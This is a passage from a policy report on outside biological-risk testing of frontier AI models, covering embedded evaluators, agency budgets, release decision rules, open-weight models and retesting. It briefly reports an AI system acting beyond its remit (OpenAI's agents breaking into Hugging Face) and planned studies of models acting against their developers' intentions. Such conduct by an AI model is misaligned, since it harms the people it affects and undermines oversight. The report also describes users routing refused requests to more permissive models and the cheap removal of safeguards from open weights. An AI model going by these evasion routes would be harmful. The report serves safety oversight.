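| Federally funded research centre (proposed) | Taxpayers | The sponsoring agency | The agency, with classified parts withheld |

All four kinds of evaluator depend on someone, in practice either the companies or the government. Using more than one kind for important models would make it harder for a company or the government to suppress a bad result.

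### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These "embedded" evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and could follow a model through training and internal use, instead of seeing it only in the last weeks before release.

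Negotiations over the details were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would make it harder for evaluators to get information from staff.

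Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

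Outside review of biological risk is much more restricted. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is complete.

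Outside reviews don't yet cover every major model. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risk, although its own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose its board, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. The Next Web reports that the trust has not done so.

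OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and none of their assignments concerns biology. They will study whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, which comes close to white-box access. As of January, no outsider had tried such access on a closed model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study could be relevant to biological testing if it includes decisions about biological risk.

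Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can examine only the models, periods and questions that both sides have agreed on, and can talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI may remove evidence from Apollo's published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how each restriction limits its conclusions.

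Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since ordinary employees can question colleagues without the company choosing which ones. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the scheme as a first phase and a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

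Embedded evaluators with biological expertise could find problems that pre-release tests would not catch, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. As of late November 2026, neither company had announced a biological evaluator with that kind of access to its internal systems.

### Budgets and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent director for months. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency, NIST, now also runs the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

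The halt in publication weakens one of the main arguments for government testing. A developer can still use CAISI's private findings to fix a model, but the public can't tell whether the centre found anything or whether the developer acted on it.

Britain, by contrast, is increasing funding for its AI Security Institute. The institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models, according to Reid (2026) in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for it, Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports. That is roughly $160 million, or about 16 years of CAISSI's funding.

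The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's description. The lab will not begin by testing AI models. Hindustan Times gives a broader second aim, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

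OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million, twice the public funding, in computing, model credits, access and technical support. This arrangement suits a laboratory that uses AI to develop vaccines. If the lab later began testing the two companies' models, it would be judging products it relied on for its other work and would need separate funding and staff for the tests.

### How many models these bodies could test

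The number of evaluators needed depends on how many models cross the threshold each year. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply an average of about 21 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP from April 2025 to the end of 2028, and about 37 above 10^25. If the totals grow by a constant percentage each year, the numbers for 2028 alone would be about 51 and 61 respectively.

Assume that each evaluation takes the Code's 20 business days of testing plus 10 days to prepare and write up, that six specialists work on it full time, and that each works 220 days a year. The number of specialists needed for M models a year is then

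M × 6 × 30 / 220 ≈ 0.82 × M

Assume also that each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and that developers let evaluators use their models for free. Apart from the 20 days, these figures are guesses, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Period and threshold | New models a year | Specialists needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average to 2028, above 10^26 | 21 | 17 | $5 million |
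| Average to 2028, above 10^25 | 37 | 30 | $9 million |
| 2028 alone, above 10^26 | 51 | 42 | $13 million |
| 2028 alone, above 10^25 | 61 | 50 | $15 million |

On these assumptions, biological testing above the higher threshold would take half of CAISSI's present budget in an average year and exceed it in 2028. The centre must also test for other dangers, including hacking and chemical weapons. Britain's institute could pay for the largest of these programmes with about a fifth of its yearly budget, even before the increase.

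The real need could be higher, because companies often release models at about the same time and would not want to wait in a queue. It could also be much lower if a short test first removed about three-quarters of the models, as in the staged system described earlier. Evaluators would then fully test about 16 of the 61 models in 2028, which would take about 13 specialists, plus the staff who ran the short test.

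Finding qualified staff may be harder than paying them. They need to know enough biology to recognise dangerous help from a model and enough about AI to elicit it. Liu and colleagues had only about ten qualified biologists for each ABC-Bench task. One small paid study is weak evidence about the labour market, but outside evaluators would need even more specialised people.

Outside evaluators also compete for staff with developers, who can usually pay more. Zhang, who led the study of beginners answering biology questions while at Scale AI, moved to OpenAI in June 2026, Hindustan Times reports. The British biosecurity lab will recruit from the same small group of specialists. OpenAI's rules for its embedded evaluators include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help prevent testers from going easy on a future employer but also make a career in testing slightly less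 attractive.

With so few specialists, evaluators have to choose which tests to run. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises the American centre to start with the biological outcomes that would do the most harm, identify the model abilities that could lead to them, and build tests only for those abilities. It warns against work on less harmful risks and notes that developers already run many expensive biological tests. A government team that followed this advice could leave tests of routine laboratory knowledge to developers and use its 20 days to test the few abilities that might contribute to a pandemic.

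## From a test result to a release decision

Once a developer has the results of a biological test, it has five main options. It can release the model unchanged, or release it with stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. It can offer the model only to vetted users. It can delay the release to repair the model or run more tests, or it can decide not to release the model.

The best-known case of vetted access concerns hacking. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* describes how Anthropic limited one model to selected partners under Project Glasswing, partly to give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. In biology, OpenAI gave its GPT-Rosalind model to biodefence partners, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*.

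### Two rules for an unclear result

Most biological test results are ambiguous, so the decision depends heavily on the burden of proof. The rule can let the developer release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or require the developer to add safeguards unless someone rules the danger out.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from models on its main measure but could not rule out a doubling of beginners' success. Given this result, a developer could release similar models with no extra protection under the first rule but would have to add safeguards under the second.

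The first rule rewards weak testing, because a small or careless trial seldom shows anything. The second gives a developer that wants to avoid safeguards a reason to pay for a large trial. But hardly any test can rule out danger completely, so a strict version of this rule would require safeguards on almost every capable model, whatever the testers found.

How much proof to demand should depend on what the response costs. Suppose that a model would cause $5 billion of expected harm if it really gave attackers serious help, and that testers put the chance of this at p. The expected loss from each option, in millions of dollars, is

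loss = p × 5,000 × (1 − share of harm prevented) + cost of the option

The inputs below are invented. The last three columns give the loss for three values of p.

| Option | Harm prevented | Cost | p = 2% | p = 20% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 0% | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 80% | 100 | 120 | 300 | 900 |
| Vetted users only | 95% | 600 | 605 | 650 | 800 |
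| No release | 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With these numbers, safeguards are worth adding once the chance of danger exceeds 2.5%, but restricting the model to vetted users makes sense only above about 67%. A developer can therefore reasonably use the second rule for safeguards and something closer to the first for withholding a model. Nobody has good enough estimates to fill in such a table for a real model, but safeguards should still be justified at a lower chance of danger than restricting access whenever they work well and have small downsides.

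Delay isn't in the table because its value depends on what the developer learns. At a 20% chance of danger, another month of testing is worthwhile if the result might move the estimate below 2.5% or above 67%, but it is mostly wasted if the developer would add the same safeguards whatever the result.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

Both companies have applied the second rule when judging whether a model could help beginners. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology, the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

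Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Ho and Berg quote its explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic's *System card* (2025) based this conclusion on evidence including expert red-teaming, virology questions and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes that trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The index listed no human trial for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI had run one on GPT-4. Trials with groups that small can seldom rule out a moderate benefit, so a developer relying on one under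 the second rule would nearly always end up adding safeguards.

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified. They thought the tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots let amateurs build biological weapons, but made that possibility plausible enough to warrant precautions. They also noted that OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. Two similar models can therefore get different protections because their developers ran different tests.

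By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses CB-1. The company treats Opus 5 as having crossed it because the model is more capable than earlier ones that were put in that category as a precaution. Anthropic filters exchanges as they happen, controls who can be exempted from the filters, rewards people who report weaknesses, and guards the model's parameters against theft.

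For CB-2, Anthropic seems to require more positive evidence before it says a model has crossed the threshold. Although Opus 5 matched or slightly beat the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed it, because other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. The decision on Mythos 5 had been closer. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then Anthropic had reworded CB-2. It called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

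The label mattered less than it might seem because Anthropic applied protective measures for both thresholds anyway, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. The article argues that gaps in measurement still push decisions towards "not crossed", because an ability that no test can detect counts as absent. It proposes intermediate warning levels that would trigger precautions while the evidence was incomplete. These would extend the second rule to the higher threshold without anyone having to claim that a model had reached it.

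Anthropic says that when the right safeguards are already in place, deciding exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less consequential", and that it may discuss the question in less detail. It may also skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. The invented figures above support this approach, since safeguards are the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. But safeguards can fail, as they did for eleven months on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and the company then needs to know how dangerous the model is without them.

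*RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's February 2026 policy now puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, set out in regular reports covering all its models. An overall assessment can account for safeguards and who has access, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company broke its own rule. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3 but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down.

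### Whether outside findings have changed a release

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest public case of an outside biological finding that changed a model before release. No such finding is publicly known to have stopped a release. The government's concern about Claude Fable led Anthropic to withdraw a model, but that concern was about hacking and came after the release.

This record is hard to interpret. Developers may have fixed most problems before outside testing began, or the testers may have had too little time and access to find problems. A developer could also have received a worrying report, released the model anyway and kept the report private.

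Third-party test results have played a small part in Anthropic's published decisions about biological risk. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests of Opus 5, and the card's summary of the CB-2 decision cites automated tests and a comparison with Mythos 5 but no outside assessment. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no similar arrangement for biology.

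*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence afterwards and agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but found weaknesses in the assessment. Anthropic's decision relied mainly on the judgement of what may have been fewer than ten experts. In one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, the human participants had two to three hours each, while the model was limited to a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Reviewers who see only published evidence can spot such a problem but can't rerun the test to measure its effect.

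### Why open-weight models need a different decision

The second rule assumes that added safeguards will keep working. RAND's 2026 tests of open-weight models with near-frontier abilities give strong reason to doubt this once a developer has published a model's parameters. Removing the safeguards was easy and cheap, and Guerra said that many capable actors could do it.

Developers can try to build tamper-resistant safeguards into the model, but Guerra is unsure that anyone will ever succeed. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data also has limits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model not trained on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document that contained the answer. Nobody has tested whether such a model, with a search tool, does as well on complex real tasks as one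 that learned the subject in training. It may well do worse, since experts search their own fields better than others do. For protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that reversing this kind of filtering takes few resources.

In the invented example, suppose that safeguards on an open-weight model would prevent only 5% of the harm instead of 80%. At a 20% chance of danger, they would cost $100 million and save only $50 million. The developer would then choose between publishing the parameters, with an expected loss of $1,000 million, and keeping the model on its own servers with working safeguards, with an expected loss of $300 million. Hosting would be better unless open publication brought at least $700 million in extra benefits. A test result that justifies adding a filter to a closed model can therefore also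 justify keeping another model's parameters private.

The size of those benefits is in dispute. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate after the safeguards on closed models had blocked the work. This is good evidence for the argument in cybersecurity, but it applies less well to biology, where defenders often can't fix a weakness with a software update.

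The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* accepts far greater harm. It estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons might cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, though this estimate is very uncertain. It still judges the benefits larger, mainly because it expects open models to reduce the later risk that people lose control of AI. Its author would not actively campaign for such releases because the benefits are so uncertain. Someone who accepts the estimate of deaths but doubts that open models reduce the risk of losing control would draw the opposite conclusion.

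A developer should base its release decision on the most dangerous version of the model that users could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to maximise its dangerous abilities, including in biology, before releasing the model. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Few other developers seem to test this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

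### What a four-month lag implies

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January. *Five Things* puts the gap at 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, so the estimated lag depends on the measure. The true lag is probably longer than four months, because Epoch generously counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the old frontier in at least 5% of repeated statistical samples, and because companies hold back some of their strongest models. The lag in biology may also differ from the lag in general ability.

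Even an eight-month lag between closed and open-weight models changes the purpose of testing. The first model to reach a dangerous ability will usually be a closed one, whose developer can filter and monitor its use. If outsiders test only that model, they examine the ability where safeguards are strongest. An open-weight model with much the same ability may follow within months, and its safeguards may not last.

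Testing the first model is still valuable as a warning, as long as the findings are made public. If evaluators report a dangerous ability on the day a closed model comes out, DNA suppliers and health agencies have perhaps four months to prepare before anyone can download a similar model.

The first open-weight model to match the ability of an existing closed model needs its own full test, even though it is no more capable. Waiving the test because a closed model with equal scores has already passed would not account for the most important difference, which is that people can download the open model. Once they can, the case for withholding later open models with the same ability is weaker, so the decision about the first one is especially important.

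### What a single test misses

A developer's own staff begin using a model before it is released, so a test just before release comes too late to inform the decision to give them access. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 warn that slow evaluations based on expert judgement will become less practical as models improve, and that internal use of powerful models will make this worse. A short biological test before wide internal use would partly address these problems.

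After release, customers may train the model on their own data, and the developer may connect it to search or to biological tools. Lee and colleagues found that agents could already begin to operate the biological tools. Updates also come quickly. Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and one for Opus 5 on 24 July. It based the biological assessment of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Mythos 5. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but a mistake about the reference model carries over to every model assessed against it.

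Trusted-access programmes create another gap, because vetted users may get a version with fewer restrictions than the one outsiders tested. GovAI wants evaluators to close this gap. Guerra points to existing controls on human genome data as a model for such programmes, but deciding whom to trust is difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that they were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not say whether they intended harm. Such scientists might easily pass a check of qualifications.

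The same disclosure shows that monitoring can find problems a test can't. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, adds that in one case the company's filters kept a researcher from using its stronger models, so the researcher did the work with weaker ones. In another, a platform that resold access to Claude forwarded refused requests to other companies' more permissive models. A test of one model's refusals can't detect either problem. One company's monitoring also can't follow a user to another company, which is why RAND wants companies and governments to share warning signs.

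### When to test again

A fixed schedule, such as the six-monthly studies that Ho and Berg suggest, catches slow changes that nobody reported, but it can leave a sudden change untested for months. A good rule would therefore combine it with specific triggers, and the following would cover the main gaps.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer plans wide internal use | A short test of ability, without safeguards |
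| An update scores clearly higher on the short test | Full evaluation of the new version |
| The developer adds a search tool, a biological tool or a fine-tuning service | The model with that addition |
| Vetted users get a less restricted version | That version, with its access checks |
| Filters fail, or monitoring finds serious misuse | The safeguards, including those on older and weaker models |
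| The developer plans to publish the parameters | The most dangerous version that users could make |
| Six months pass with none of these | The short test, with current tools |

Repeating the full evaluation every time would overwhelm the evaluators. If each yearly evaluation takes about 0.82 specialists, as assumed earlier, testing 20 models twice a year would take another 33 people. Most repeats should therefore be short, with a full evaluation only if the result has changed. SecureBio argues for running the same test in the same configuration each time, so that a higher score reflects a change in the model and not in the method. Testers should still add a second run with the latest tools, because an attacker would use them.

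After a bad repeat result for an open-weight model, the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. But DNA suppliers can use the result to decide what to screen for, and health agencies can use it to decide what to prepare for. The next developer can also consider it before publishing a stronger model.
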